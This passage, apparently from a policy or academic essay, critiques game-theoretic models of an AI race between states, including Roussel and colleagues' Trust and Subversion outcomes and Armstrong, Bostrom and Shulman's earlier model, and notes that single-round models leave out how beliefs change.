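The confidence levels in the table above depend on illustrative payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but the table helps locate the disagreement. Making a mutual race more dangerous changes nothing by itself, because a state still gains by racing alone. The result changes when racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. Persuading a government to accept limits therefore requires showing that a lone racer would not gain much or that cooperation has benefits of its own, not just warning that a mutual race would be terrible.

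Roussel and colleagues use their model in the same way, varying the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about the technology. Their model produces two outcomes, which they call Trust and Subversion, that do not occur in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. They attribute these outcomes to letting a catastrophe count as worse than a rival's victory and to limiting states to a choice between racing and pausing, where the older model allowed any level of safety.

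The first change seems reasonable, since extinction is worse than defeat. The second is more doubtful. Roussel and colleagues defend it as closer to how governments decide, but governments can also license developers, limit chips or delay only the most dangerous projects. If a result disappeared when these options were added, it would be weak evidence about the real choice. Their model also has only two states, so no third state can free-ride on an attack or gain while two rivals damage each other.

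Single-round models also leave out how beliefs change. In the example with A and B, the table shows the contest before and after B becomes afraid of losing, but not how long B takes to change its mind, whether A notices, or whether A could reassure B before both had committed to spending more. Answering those questions requires a model in which beliefs change over time, and evidence about how governments form them.
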